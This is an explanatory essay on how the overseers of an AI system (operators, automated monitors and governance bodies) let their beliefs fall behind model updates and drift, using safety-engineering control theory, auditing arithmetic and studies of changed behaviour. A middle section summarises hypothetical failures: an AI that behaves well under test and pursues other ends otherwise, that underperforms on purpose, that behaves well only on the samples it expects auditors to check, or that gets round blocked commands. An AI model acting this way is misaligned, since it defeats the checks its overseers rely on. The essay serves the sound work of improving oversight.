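# How operators, monitors and governance bodies keep their beliefs about a changing AI system up to date

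## Who holds beliefs about an AI system, and how does the system change?

Three groups usually share oversight of an AI system, which is the work of keeping it within safe limits while people use it. Operators use the system, supervise it or review its output from day to day. Automated monitors, which are programs and often AI models themselves, track what the system does and raise alerts or block actions. Governance bodies, such as safety committees, boards, regulators and outside evaluators, decide or advise on whether and how anyone may use it. All three act on beliefs formed earlier about how the system behaves and how reliable it is. Developers keep changing the system, and if these beliefs aren't updated, its overseers apply to the new version the checks that suited the old one.

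Suppose an imaginary software company has a coding agent, an AI model with tools for editing files and running commands, that runs on OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex. In *Deprecations*, its running list of models being withdrawn, OpenAI gave three months' notice that this model would shut down on 23 July 2026 and named gpt-5.5 as the substitute. On the evening of 22 July, an engineer switches the agent to gpt-5.5 by changing one line in a settings file. The next morning, the reviewer who approves the agent's code still reads database changes line by line and skims the tests, because the old agent was weak at database changes and good at tests. The monitor still raises alerts at a threshold someone chose in March after looking through a few weeks of the old agent's commands. The safety committee's risk report still gives the old agent's test results. The new agent may well be better, but the reviewer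 may now be reading the wrong files closely, and nobody has grounds for thinking that the old threshold still separates harmless commands from harmful ones.

### The control loop

Safety engineers had terms for this situation before coding agents existed. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) presents an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models describe an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next, and the recommended remedies are stronger parts or barriers between them. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Someone or something has to keep a system within its limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, which can happen even when every part works.

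The basic unit of STAMP is a loop. A controller is any person, program or organisation that acts to keep a system within safe limits. It sends control actions to the controlled process, which is whatever it is trying to control, and it receives feedback, meaning information about how that process is behaving. To choose its next action it needs some picture of the process, and Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for practising engineers, call this picture the process model: the controller's "internal beliefs", as they put it. In a person it goes by the name of mental model. (A process model is a set of beliefs about a system. It is never the AI model itself.)

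Software also has process models, though these are beliefs only in a thin sense. In the handbook's account of the Mars Polar Lander, the software had to cut the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected with sensors in the legs. Unfolding the legs in flight produced the same signal, so the program's stored state switched to "landed" about 40 metres above the surface, and the program cut the engines. The sensors behaved as expected, and the program met its requirements, which did not mention the false signal. In that case, bad feedback corrupted the process model. In the coding agent case, the process model was accurate until the process changed. Leveson allows for both ways a process model can become wrong.

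The handbook's main subject is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a four-step method for finding such flaws before they cause an accident. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or system states, that lead to them. For the coding agent, one loss is customers losing data, and the hazard that leads to it is unsafe code in the released product. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of all the loops. Next they ask how each control action could do harm. The reviewer might fail to reject a bad change, reject an urgent good one, decide too late, or stop checking too early. Finally they look for reasons why a sensible controller would do any of this, such as a mental model that still describes last week's agent.

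The handbook also derives the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so its process model must track whether the aircraft is skidding, which requires wheel speeds. Similarly, the reviewer has to decide how closely to read each change, so she needs an accurate idea of where this agent goes wrong. That requires recent error rates by type of task and the version of the model that wrote the code. If the review screen leaves out the version, she lacks feedback she needs for that decision, as a brake unit would without wheel speeds.

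Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in many comparisons it found every scenario that older methods found and many more. They make this claim in a handbook that deliberately omits references, so readers cannot check it there. STPA's vocabulary is useful whether or not the claim is true.

### Three layers

A real system has many control loops stacked on one another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. People at the bottom of its hierarchy directly control a process that includes an AI system. Managers, executives, regulators and the law sit above them, each controlling the level below and receiving feedback from it. The paper analyzes only the bottom loop in detail, with a human controller, and tries the analysis on a single hypothetical case (an intelligence agency's agent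 that scans chats for bomb threats). It identifies where things could go wrong but has no data on how often they do.

Grouped by the kind of controller, the hierarchy has three layers. For the coding agent they look like this:

| Layer | Beliefs it acts on | Feedback it gets | Control actions open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance bodies | Whether the agent is safe enough for a given use, and with which safeguards | Risk reports, test results, incident reports | Approve, restrict or stop a use; demand further tests |
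| Operators | Where the agent errs, and which work needs close reading | Individual outputs, their own corrections, alerts | Accept, correct or reject work; change instructions and permissions; switch the agent off |
| Automated monitors | What normal and harmful actions look like | Commands, logs, sometimes the model's written reasoning | Raise an alert, block an action, pass a case to a person |

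Authority runs down the table and feedback runs up. Monitors control the agent but are themselves controlled by whoever writes their instructions and sets their thresholds. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft automation in the same way, as both a controller of the aircraft's physical systems and a process controlled by the crew. A safety committee seldom watches the agent at work, so most of what it believes about the agent has passed through one of the other two layers.

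A monitor's beliefs are easier to overlook than the reviewer's. Barrett and colleagues say that when the controller is an AI model, its understanding of the process comes from its training. A monitor's prompt adds to this understanding, usually by describing what the agent is for and what it must not do. The alert threshold also reflects a belief about the agent. Suppose the monitor gives every command a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the team set the alert at 70 because about one in a thousand of the old agent's commands scored higher and most of those deserved a look. That threshold reflects a belief about the old agent, although nobody would have thought to record it as one. A new agent may write longer commands, which could push harmless ones past 70, or it may do something harmful in a style that scores 40.

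### The ways a system changes

An AI system includes more than an AI model, and any part of it can change. Some changes are updates, which somebody decides on and carries out. Others are drift, which is gradual change in the system, its use or its safeguards that nobody decided on as a whole.

The most obvious update is new weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) describes a case from September 2023, when Tesla released a new beta version of its driving software and one driver's car swerved towards the median of a highway. Several other drivers reported similar trouble. These drivers' accounts don't show whether the new version was worse on average, but they do show operators learning about a change from its consequences. A developer can also train existing weights further. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs far less than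 training a model from scratch but can greatly change how the model behaves. Each saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint, and models with the same name can be different checkpoints.

Other changes leave the weights alone. A new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request) takes effect at once, and one added sentence can stop a coding agent from asking before it deletes files. Barrett and colleagues list changes to the system prompt, fine-tuned replacements and new safeguards among the control actions available to the people who run an AI system. They do not dwell on the implication that one controller's fix changes the system for other controllers without notice. For example, an engineer who tightens the prompt after an incident also makes the monitor's threshold a little less accurate.

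Tools and permissions change as well. When OpenAI withdrew its model codex-mini-latest in February 2026, it also ended support for the older shell tool (the tool through which a model runs commands) that worked only with that model, so customers who switched models changed tools at the same time. Changes to the serving infrastructure, the software and machines that run a model and pass requests to it, are harder to see from outside. In August 2026 OpenAI closed its Assistants API, one of the interfaces that other companies' programs used to reach its models, and directed developers to a newer one. A program that switches interfaces can behave differently even if it keeps the same model.

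Safeguards, the measures that prevent, detect or limit harmful behaviour, also have their own versions. In October 2025, OpenAI retired text-moderation-007, a monitor that screened text for harmful content, and replaced it with another model. Access rules are safeguards too. OpenAI introduced two tiers of access to its models for approved security defenders, according to its *Changelog* for 7 August 2026.

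The last kind of change, in what people use the system for, requires no action by the developer. Leveson gives the example of implanted pacemakers, whose original safety analysis assumed adult patients who would lie quietly in the doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, the analysis no longer held, even though the device could have been identical. A company's use of a coding agent can drift in the same way. The company might approve the agent for fixing typing errors and a year later find it altering payment code, probably after a series of steps that each looked reasonable.

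### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

The best-known attempt to measure a change of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the same questions of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. They call the differences they found drift, but the differences resulted from an update, because OpenAI released each version on purpose. OpenAI has since withdrawn these models, so the results are now of historical interest.

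Some of the differences between March and June were large. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes in a set of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The share of opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. GPT-4 also gave direct answers to fewer of the questions that a model is supposed to refuse. That share fell from 21% to 5%, and from 78% to 31% when the researchers added a popular jailbreak, a prompt that people use to get round refusals. A governance body interested in misuse would therefore have seen an improvement in the same version that broke some developers' software.

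A system's average score can stay fairly steady while many of its individual answers change. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between two versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Someone who had learned which kinds of question GPT-4 got wrong in March would have had to relearn some of this.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), a sharp reply to the first version of the paper, accepted that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but denied that the paper showed any loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, whereas behaviour is what it does with the prompt it is given, and fine-tuning easily changes behaviour. In the programming test, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. These stopped the code from running, so the test counted it as a failure. The later version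 of the paper by Chen and colleagues shows that the critics were right about this test. Although the headline figure had collapsed, the model had become better at programming: with the extra text removed, GPT-4's pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

The prime number results are harder to interpret. The first version of the study tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost everything prime and the June version almost everything composite, which suggested that both were guessing. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test, and the fall from 84% to 51% includes them. This result only weakly rebuts the suggestion of guessing, because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out those with small factors. About two thirds of the composites between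 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, so a rule that calls those composite and everything else prime would score roughly 84% on such a test. The March score is therefore consistent with GPT-4 having used such a rule, but does not prove that it did. The critics did reproduce one change, so it is not in dispute. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

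For some controllers, the distinction between capability and behaviour hardly matters. A program that expects bare code stops working when the code arrives with marks around it, however good the code is. In the same study, a question-answering program built on GPT-4 improved from 1.2% of final answers correct in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the March version often failed to use the format that the program required. A developer who concluded in March that GPT-4 was useless for that program would have been right, even though the score understated the model's capability. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that users whose workflows have broken get little comfort from hearing that the model still has the capability.

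### Names and notices in 2026

In 2023, part of the complaint was that nobody outside the company could tell what had changed. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the missing release notes might be a bigger story than any decline. OpenAI now announces much more. It keeps a dated changelog and marks every model as active, deprecated (still working, but with an announced shutdown date) or shut down. It emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire, and offers a data field that lets their software look up the shutdown date. OpenAI's stated policy, as of November 2026, is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, including coding models. The notice for preview models may be as short as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten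 any of these periods.

The version name gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to a dated snapshot, while gpt-5 is an alias that the provider can point at different snapshots. Customers can stay on one version by using its dated name, but only until the provider shuts that snapshot down. Even with a dated name, customers can be unsure what a retirement notice covers. In *Clarification needed*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, a team running gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 in production asked whether a notice applied only to that snapshot or to the whole gpt-5-mini family. OpenAI lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for both names.

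Beliefs about a named model do not stay useful for long under this regime. The gpt-5 snapshot will shut down sixteen months after the date in its name. In June 2026 OpenAI was recommending gpt-image-2 to customers of its older image models, and on 10 November it announced that gpt-image-2 would shut down the following February. OpenAI is also closing its Evals dashboard, which customers could use to test models, and directing them to another product. The dashboard closes on 30 November, eleven days before gpt-5 shuts down, so some customers will have to rebuild their tests just when they most need them to check a replacement for gpt-5.

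A retirement notice gives a date and the name of the substitute model, but not how the substitute will behave differently in a particular company's workflow. OpenAI therefore advises customers to run representative requests against both models and compare the results before they switch. Mohanty and colleagues note that models end up in settings their developers never planned for and that exhaustive testing in each one is impractical, so updates often arrive silently or with little explanation. OpenAI emails the notice to the customer who uses the model through its interface, who in the imaginary company is an engineer. The reviewer, the person who set the alert threshold and the safety committee hear about the change only if the engineer tells them.

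### Two gaps

Leveson considers a process model correct when it agrees with both the actual state of the process and the models that other controllers use. A model can meet either condition without the other, so there are two gaps to distinguish, one between a layer's beliefs and the system, and one between the beliefs of two layers.

A mismatch between different people's beliefs about a system can do harm by itself. In 1998 controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the sun. One factor, in Leveson's account, was that nobody had told the operators about a functional change to a procedure for spinning down the spacecraft's gyroscopes, so they understood the procedure differently from the people who had changed it.

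However, groups can agree about a system and all be wrong. Leveson also describes the loss of a Milstar satellite, whose launch vehicle flew with wrong data on its software load tape. Investigators found that nobody had tested the software with the actual tape. Each group involved in testing had wrongly assumed that another group was doing it.

The coding company could easily end up in the same state. If its reviewer, its monitor's prompt and its safety committee all base their picture of the agent on the same spring risk report, those pictures will match perfectly on 23 July but describe a version of the agent that no longer exists. Each will also have its own lag, the time between a change in the system and the matching change in a controller's process model. The reviewer may notice something odd within a week, while the committee waits for its next report. During that time the gap between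 the two layers grows because the reviewer's beliefs have started to catch up with the system, so a disagreement between layers can be a sign that one of them has noticed a change. Comparing what two layers believe takes a meeting or a look at their documents, whereas finding out whether either of them is right means testing the system again.

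## Why do those beliefs fall behind the system?

A controller's process model stays the same until something updates it, such as feedback showing that the system now behaves differently or a report from someone who knows about the change. *Engineering a Safer World* gives four reasons why a process model may disagree with the process. The model may have been wrong from the start, the feedback that should correct it may be missing or wrong, the controller may draw the wrong conclusion from sound feedback, or time lags may not have been accounted for. The last three explain how an accurate belief becomes inaccurate.

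### Missing, late and misleading feedback

A controller can only respond to what it can observe, or as Leveson puts it, "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". Before an airliner crashed near Cali in Colombia, its crew were searching for a waypoint (a set of coordinates used in navigation) that was behind the aircraft. The cockpit displays did not show waypoints behind the aircraft, which made it harder for the crew to realise where this one was.

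A controller can also lack feedback that another part of the company has. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own code. One type of failure it lists is information that exists but does not appear in the controller's usual view. For example, the version of the agent that wrote a change might be recorded in a log that the reviewer never opens.

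More accurate feedback often takes longer to arrive. A water supplier can measure the chlorine left in the water, which gives a quick hint of contamination, or test samples for bacteria, which is more accurate but slower. Leveson thinks a safe water supply needs both. Overseers of a coding agent face a similar choice between counting alerts, which takes seconds, and having an engineer examine finished work, which may take days. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both describe monitoring that reviews their internal agents' sessions after they end. A monitor's risk score can therefore reach the reviewer after she has accepted the code, too late for that decision but still useful for later ones.

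Software controllers can also fall behind when information reaches them late. Analysts of a missile defence system found that its launch station could switch from simulated missiles to live ones shortly before the fire control computer received notice of the switch. In that interval, the computer could send live missiles a command meant for a test. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, found a similar flaw in a toy example of a water heater whose software picks its own control settings. If the software is slow to record a change in the incoming flow, it picks settings for the old flow and the water may overheat. Both findings come from analysis on paper, so they show only that a delay could have these effects.

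Feedback that measures the wrong thing may be harder to notice, because the figures keep arriving and look fine. Carlucci and colleagues describe feedback that is accurate but measures only a property that tends to accompany the one that matters. Suppose the coding company judges its agent by the share of changes that pass the tests. When engineers wrote the tests, that share was a reasonable guide to whether the code worked. If the new agent writes more of its own tests, the share can rise while the code gets worse.

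They call one version of this problem codebase saturation. The agent reads the existing code before each task and adds to it afterwards, so over several months the tests, documentation and examples of normal code come to reflect the agent's judgement. Any consistent bias in the agent then ends up in the tests that should catch it. The agent's explanations of its code can also mislead. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm that the code does what the agent says, instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues think this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time. If they are right, a new version that only explains itself better could earn more trust than it deserves.

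Finally, feedback can be accurate when a controller receives it and become outdated later. The safety committee's test results became outdated when the engineer switched models, but the written results looked the same as before.

### Asynchronous evolution

The problem can also begin with the people who make a change, rather than in the channel between the system and its controller. Leveson uses the term asynchronous evolution, which she credits to the industrial accident researcher Leplat, for cases in which one part of a system changes and related parts do not. The people responsible may plan a change carefully but neglect its effects on other parts. Asynchronous evolution can also be unplanned, when one part of a well-designed system deteriorates.

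The Ariane 5 rocket is one of her examples. Its engineers kept the software from its predecessor, Ariane 4, for the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's position and orientation. But Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, which broke an assumption in that software, and the flight failed shortly after launch.

In 1994, American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had newer, jam-resistant radios, and the helicopters' older radios could not pick up their transmissions. The Air Force had foreseen this kind of mismatch and told its pilots to switch to an older radio mode when talking to certain types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not on the list. By then the mission had also changed, and someone key to communication between the Air Force and the Army had left. Lists of who needs special treatment after a change also need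 updating, including lists of who should hear about a new model.

In the imaginary company, the engineer could test gpt-5.5 thoroughly for her own purpose, find it better, and still leave the monitor with a threshold that suited the old agent. Better feedback about the agent would help the person who set that threshold discover the problem eventually. The engineer might have prevented the problem by asking beforehand who else relied on the old agent's behavior.

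Asynchronous evolution is hard to avoid when layers work at different speeds. Standards can take years to develop or change, which may keep them behind current technology. Leveson notes that a common response is to let lower levels decide more, because they get their information sooner, and that they may have to alter the procedures they are given in periods of quick change. This helps the lower levels, but unless they report what they altered, the safety committee will be out of date about both the agent and how its own staff control it.

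### Mistaken beliefs about an AI system

What do people get wrong about an AI system in particular? Barrett and colleagues describe six scenarios in which a human controller's process model fails. Three of them concern the system's goals:

- Its developers may have trained it towards a flawed statement of what they wanted (outer misalignment).
- Training may have produced a system that pursues something else entirely (inner misalignment).
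- The system may recognise that it is under test, behave well, and pursue other ends when it is less likely to be caught (deceptive alignment).

In all three, the tests before release fail to show the difference, so the controller's beliefs were wrong from the start.

The remaining scenarios have more to do with change. A controller may underestimate the system's capability, either because new abilities have emerged or because the system performed below its ability in tests (sandbagging). The controller's safeguards then suit a weaker system than the one in use. A controller may also overestimate the system and give it work it cannot do. In the sixth scenario, the conditions of use move away from those in training. The system performs poorly, monitoring does not detect this, and the safety procedures no longer apply.

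A single update can cause both errors about capability. The new coding agent might find ways around blocked commands that the old one never found, and also write worse tests. The company would underestimate how much harm it could do and overestimate how well it writes tests. Believing the new agent is "better" overall wouldn't correct either mistake.

None of the six scenarios is specifically about change through updates. Barrett and colleagues list such change, along with learning during use, among the aspects of an AI system that a controller may misunderstand. This makes some sense, since an update can lead to several of the six failures and is not itself a mistaken belief. But it means the scheme covers the moment of the update only thinly. The scheme has a separate life-cycle phase for system updates, which Barrett and colleagues leave for later work.

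Their hypothetical intelligence agency, which uses an AI agent to scan chats for bomb threats, illustrates how changes can go unnoticed. When the overseers add a keyword to the agent's instructions, the agent may start flagging far too many chats, or its whole approach may shift so that it detects fewer threats than before. The overseers know exactly what they altered, but they don't know how it affected the agent. In another example, the agent stays the same but the suspects adopt new coded language. The overseers check samples of the agent's output, but they might miscalculate its error rate, or the agent might predict which chats they will sample and behave well only on those.

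An outdated belief may cause no harm for months, so nobody has much reason to check it. Following Leveson, Barrett and colleagues describe control systems that degrade over time as process models go out of date and organisations grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong. Several weaknesses can build up before some event exposes them together.

### A sudden gap and a slow one

Carlucci and colleagues bring these causes together in one of the eight hazards they identify for a company that uses its own coding agent: safeguards that do not match what the deployed model can do or how independently it works. To find out how this mismatch could arise without anything breaking, they use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts using FRAM describe work as a set of linked activities and look for harm that arises when ordinary variation in several of them combines. The model Carlucci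 and colleagues built has four main activities: a developer gives the agent tasks, the agent writes code, tests and reviewers determine whether the code is accepted, and a monitor examines the agent's sessions. Another activity, setting policy, affects all four through system prompts, permissions, review rules and alert thresholds.

When this hazard arises suddenly, they call it "model swap discontinuity". A company upgrades the model and the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring still suits the previous model. This could happen when staff get a new model before it has been fully tested, or before anyone has adapted the monitors to it. It happened in the imaginary company on the evening of 22 July.

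The slow route, "correlated control drift", works through many small decisions over weeks and months. Exceptions to the permission rules accumulate. Someone deletes monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. The review requirements stay the same while the number of changes to review grows, and nobody revises the system prompt after a model upgrade. Each decision can be sensible on its own. They add up because they respond to the same pressures, namely productivity, tiredness with alerts and growing trust in the agent, and so they all tend to loosen control. In this case the outdated belief is about the safeguards. Each controller relaxes a little on the assumption that the others are as strict as they used to be. (Public safety frameworks, the authors add, do not say who keeps the underlying policies current.)

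The shared direction matters, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a harmful change must get past four checks, each of which misses one in ten, and the misses are independent. Then one harmful change in 10,000 gets through. If every check loosens until it misses one in five, 16 in 10,000 get through. The person responsible for each check sees only that its misses have doubled, but sixteen times as many harmful changes now get past all four. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an AI reviewer or monitor may share blind spots with the agent it checks.

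Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that either of these two patterns occurs at any company. They worked only from public documents, although FRAM is meant for work that analysts have observed. They say that other analysts could reasonably have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. Language models suggested some of the candidate patterns, and Carlucci and colleagues call their results a set of candidates, not a complete list. They did drop two early patterns that did not hold up, which is mildly reassuring. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the patterns do not account for an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade its overseers. Barrett and colleagues do consider such an agent, but the two papers share an author and a method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

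Of the two patterns, model swap discontinuity needs less evidence. It requires only that a new model behave differently enough to upset the old settings, and the differences that Chen and colleagues measured between versions of GPT-4 make that easy to believe. Correlated drift depends on the further claim that the pressures on different parts of a company mostly push the same way. That is plausible, but some pressures push the other way. Carlucci and colleagues themselves list overcorrection after an incident as a type of failure, and a company may respond to an incident by tightening everything at once. They also recommend figures that developers could report to reveal drift, and settling the question would require data of that kind.

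### What a delay costs

Even a controller with accurate, prompt feedback needs time to notice a change. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 tasks a day and the company's auditors check a random 1% of them, or 100 a day. They have found 20 failures in 2,000 audits, a rate of 1%. An update then raises the true failure rate to 4%, and nobody tells the auditors. For simplicity, assume that they recognise every failure they audit and get each result at once.

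If the auditors pool all their results, old and new, their estimate after *n* new audits will be about

(20 + 0.04*n*) / (2,000 + *n*).

This estimate reaches 2% when *n* is 1,000, which takes ten days. In that time the system handles 100,000 tasks, and 3,000 of them (3%) are failures that the old version would not have produced. The estimate is still only half the true rate. Reaching 3% takes 4,000 new audits, or forty days.

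Pooling works well for a system that stays the same, because more data gives a better estimate. It fails after an update because the old audits describe a different system. Auditors who give old and new audits equal weight will also take longer to notice a change if they have more old audits, and the delay grows in proportion to the number of old audits. With 4,000 old audits instead of 2,000, the estimate would need 2,000 new ones to reach 2%.

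A controller can react faster by ignoring old evidence. Suppose the auditors count only the last 200 audits and raise an alarm at four failures. At the old rate, they expect two failures in 200 audits. Each audit of the new version that replaces an old one raises the expected number by 0.03, so it reaches four after about 67 new audits, or 16 hours. By then there have been about 200 extra failures. The alarm may come earlier or later by chance, but once all 200 audits come from the new version, there is about a 96% chance that they include at least four failures.

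Detecting a change this quickly also produces false alarms. When the failure rate is still 1%, about 14% of 200-audit windows contain four or more failures by chance. Auditors who check a new window every two days will get a false alarm about once a fortnight. If they recount after every audit, the count will climb to four about once every five or six days. A team tired of false alarms might raise the threshold to six failures, which cuts them to about 1.6% of windows but doubles the expected delay. Carlucci and colleagues describe this kind of reasonable relaxation in their account of drift.

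Now suppose the engineer tells the auditors about the update on the day it happens. They can set the old record aside and check 10% of tasks until they have done 300 audits, which takes about seven hours. They expect three failures if the rate is still 1% and twelve if it has risen to 4%. If they treat seven or more as a sign of trouble, they will wrongly suspect about 3% of updates that left the rate at 1% and miss about 4% of updates as bad as this one. During the check, this update causes 90 extra failures. If the engineer tells them before the switch, they can run 300 typical tasks through the new version first, and in most cases none of the extra failures will reach a customer.

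| What the auditors do | New audits | Time after the update | Extra failures by then | False alarms if the rate is still 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all results until the estimate reaches 2% | 1,000 | 10 days | 3,000 | Almost none |
| Count the last 200, alarm at four failures | About 67 | 16 hours | 200 | 14% of windows |
| Count the last 200, alarm at six failures | About 133 | 32 hours | 400 | 1.6% of windows |
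| Hear of the update that day, audit 10% of tasks | 300 | 7 hours | 90 | 3% of updates |
| Hear beforehand, test before the switch | 300 | None | None, if the test catches it | 3% of updates |

In this example, advance notice prevents about 3,000 failures if auditors pool their results, and about 200 if they count the last 200 results. Auditors can also save their most sensitive check for days when there is a change to check, so they no longer have to choose between a slow alarm and frequent false alarms. This takes a message and about three days' worth of ordinary auditing. Notice helps even more when feedback is slow. If audit results took five days to come back, auditors without notice would learn of the change five days later, after another 1,500 extra failures.

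But auditors who read a notice and go on pooling their results will still need ten days. Nobody can send a notice about drift, because nobody decided on it. The change may also be much smaller. The auditors would need roughly 5,300 audits to tell a failure rate of 1.5% from one of 1%, with about a 5% chance of error either way. At 100 audits a day, that would take more than seven weeks, and the rate could well have moved again by then.

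## How well do people adjust when an AI system changes?

Unlike the auditors in that example, who counted failures and applied a rule, most operators work from impressions. After a few weeks with a coding agent, a reviewer has a sense of which changes she can accept after a quick look and which she has to read line by line. Her trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. If an update changes that reliability, she may keep accepting work that the agent now does badly (overtrust) or keep redoing work that it now does well (undertrust).

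Researchers have studied both errors, but many of their experiments show how people learn about an AI whose behavior stays the same. A few studies change the AI partway through, which makes them more relevant to what happens after an update.

### A better AI and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the classic experiment in which the AI changes partway through. Workers hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, played an assembly-line game. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes appeared one at a time, and an AI named Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. A player could accept the recommendation, which earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that computed the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80%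 of the time at first, so a player who accepted every recommendation would break even on average. The researchers generated the true labels at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

Each game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. The pattern of its errors after that depended on the player's group. In the first group, Marvin kept the same pattern of failures. In the second, it failed on a narrower set of objects, such as small blue squares, and so made no new errors. In the third, it began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Players in the third group scored lower than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn a new pattern after settling into the old one. The second group's update raised scores.

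The payoffs make this result easy to get. A player who always knew when to trust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, but accepting a single wrong answer costs 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues chose the steep penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions, which is reasonable. But because of that choice, the experiment shows that a better AI can make a team worse and provides little evidence of how often this happens. Their paper also does not report how many people took part in this comparison.

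*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports a companion experiment, without any update, that helps explain why relearning takes time. One worker played with a version of Marvin that failed on small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to override it on those, and slipped up on a small red one again before working out the full rule. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds. Players also did worse when Marvin's failures followed two rules instead of one. The experiment had 25 workers in each condition and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, so the results may overstate how quickly the average hired worker learned. A coding agent's failures are also unlikely to follow a rule as simple as "small circles".

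To work out the loss, suppose the old AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. Its user relies on it in exactly those 80 and solves the other 20 alone, getting 70% (14) of them right, so the team gets 94 right. The new AI is right on 90 of the 100 cases, but it is wrong on 8 of the 80 that the old AI got right.

| Cases | Number | Right before the update | Right after it, if the user has not noticed | Right after it, if she knows the new pattern |
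|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Only the old version right | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Only the new version right | 18 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 18 |
| Both versions wrong | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 86 | 97 |

The user who has not noticed the change gets 11 fewer cases right than the one who knows the new pattern. Overtrust accounts for 5.6 of these, since she accepts 8 wrong answers and would have solved 70% of those cases herself. Undertrust accounts for the other 5.4, since she works through 18 cases that the AI now gets right and fails on 30% of them. A careful strategy fitted to the old version can therefore do worse than accepting every answer from the new one, which would get 90 cases right compared with her 86.

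If the new AI had still got right all 80 that the old one did, the user who had not noticed the change would still have got 94. She would have started to gain from the update once she learned where the AI had improved.

### Counting the new errors

Bansal and colleagues measure this property of an update with a compatibility score. Of the cases that the old version got right, it is the share that the new version also gets right:

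compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

In the example, the score is 72/80, or 0.9. A score of 1 means the update makes no new errors. Accuracy alone does not show whether an update makes new errors, because an AI can go from 80 to 90 right answers with or without getting any of the original 80 wrong.

Ordinary training does not aim for high compatibility, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then again on 5,000 to predict which convicts would reoffend, which borrowers would default and which patients would die in hospital. With more data, the classifiers ranked cases by risk better in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score cannot come from two accurate models, because if the old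 model were right on 80% of cases, a score of 0.40 would mean that the new one was wrong on at least 48%. An old model trained on 200 examples is also weaker than most products people rely on, so these scores are probably a poor guide to how often real updates introduce new errors.

The remedy they propose is a penalty during training. Training normally minimises a loss, *L*, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. They minimise this instead:

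*L* + λ*D*,

where *D* equals *L* on examples that the old model got right and zero on all others. An error on a case that the old version handled correctly therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as any other error. With λ at zero the training ignores the old model, and with λ at one such errors count double. As λ rises, compatibility improves at little cost in performance at first and at a growing cost later. Two variants that trained the new model to imitate the old one's confidence did worse, because the old model's confidence was itself unreliable.

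The compatibility score, at least, can also be used for language models. GPT-4's medical exam results, in which accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% and 12.2% of answers changed, put the score between about 0.91 and 0.95. The lower figure assumes that 8.2% of the questions went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right, while the higher assumes that 4.2% went from right to wrong and none improved. Customers who test both models before they switch could calculate the score for their own work by comparing the results case by case instead of comparing two averages.

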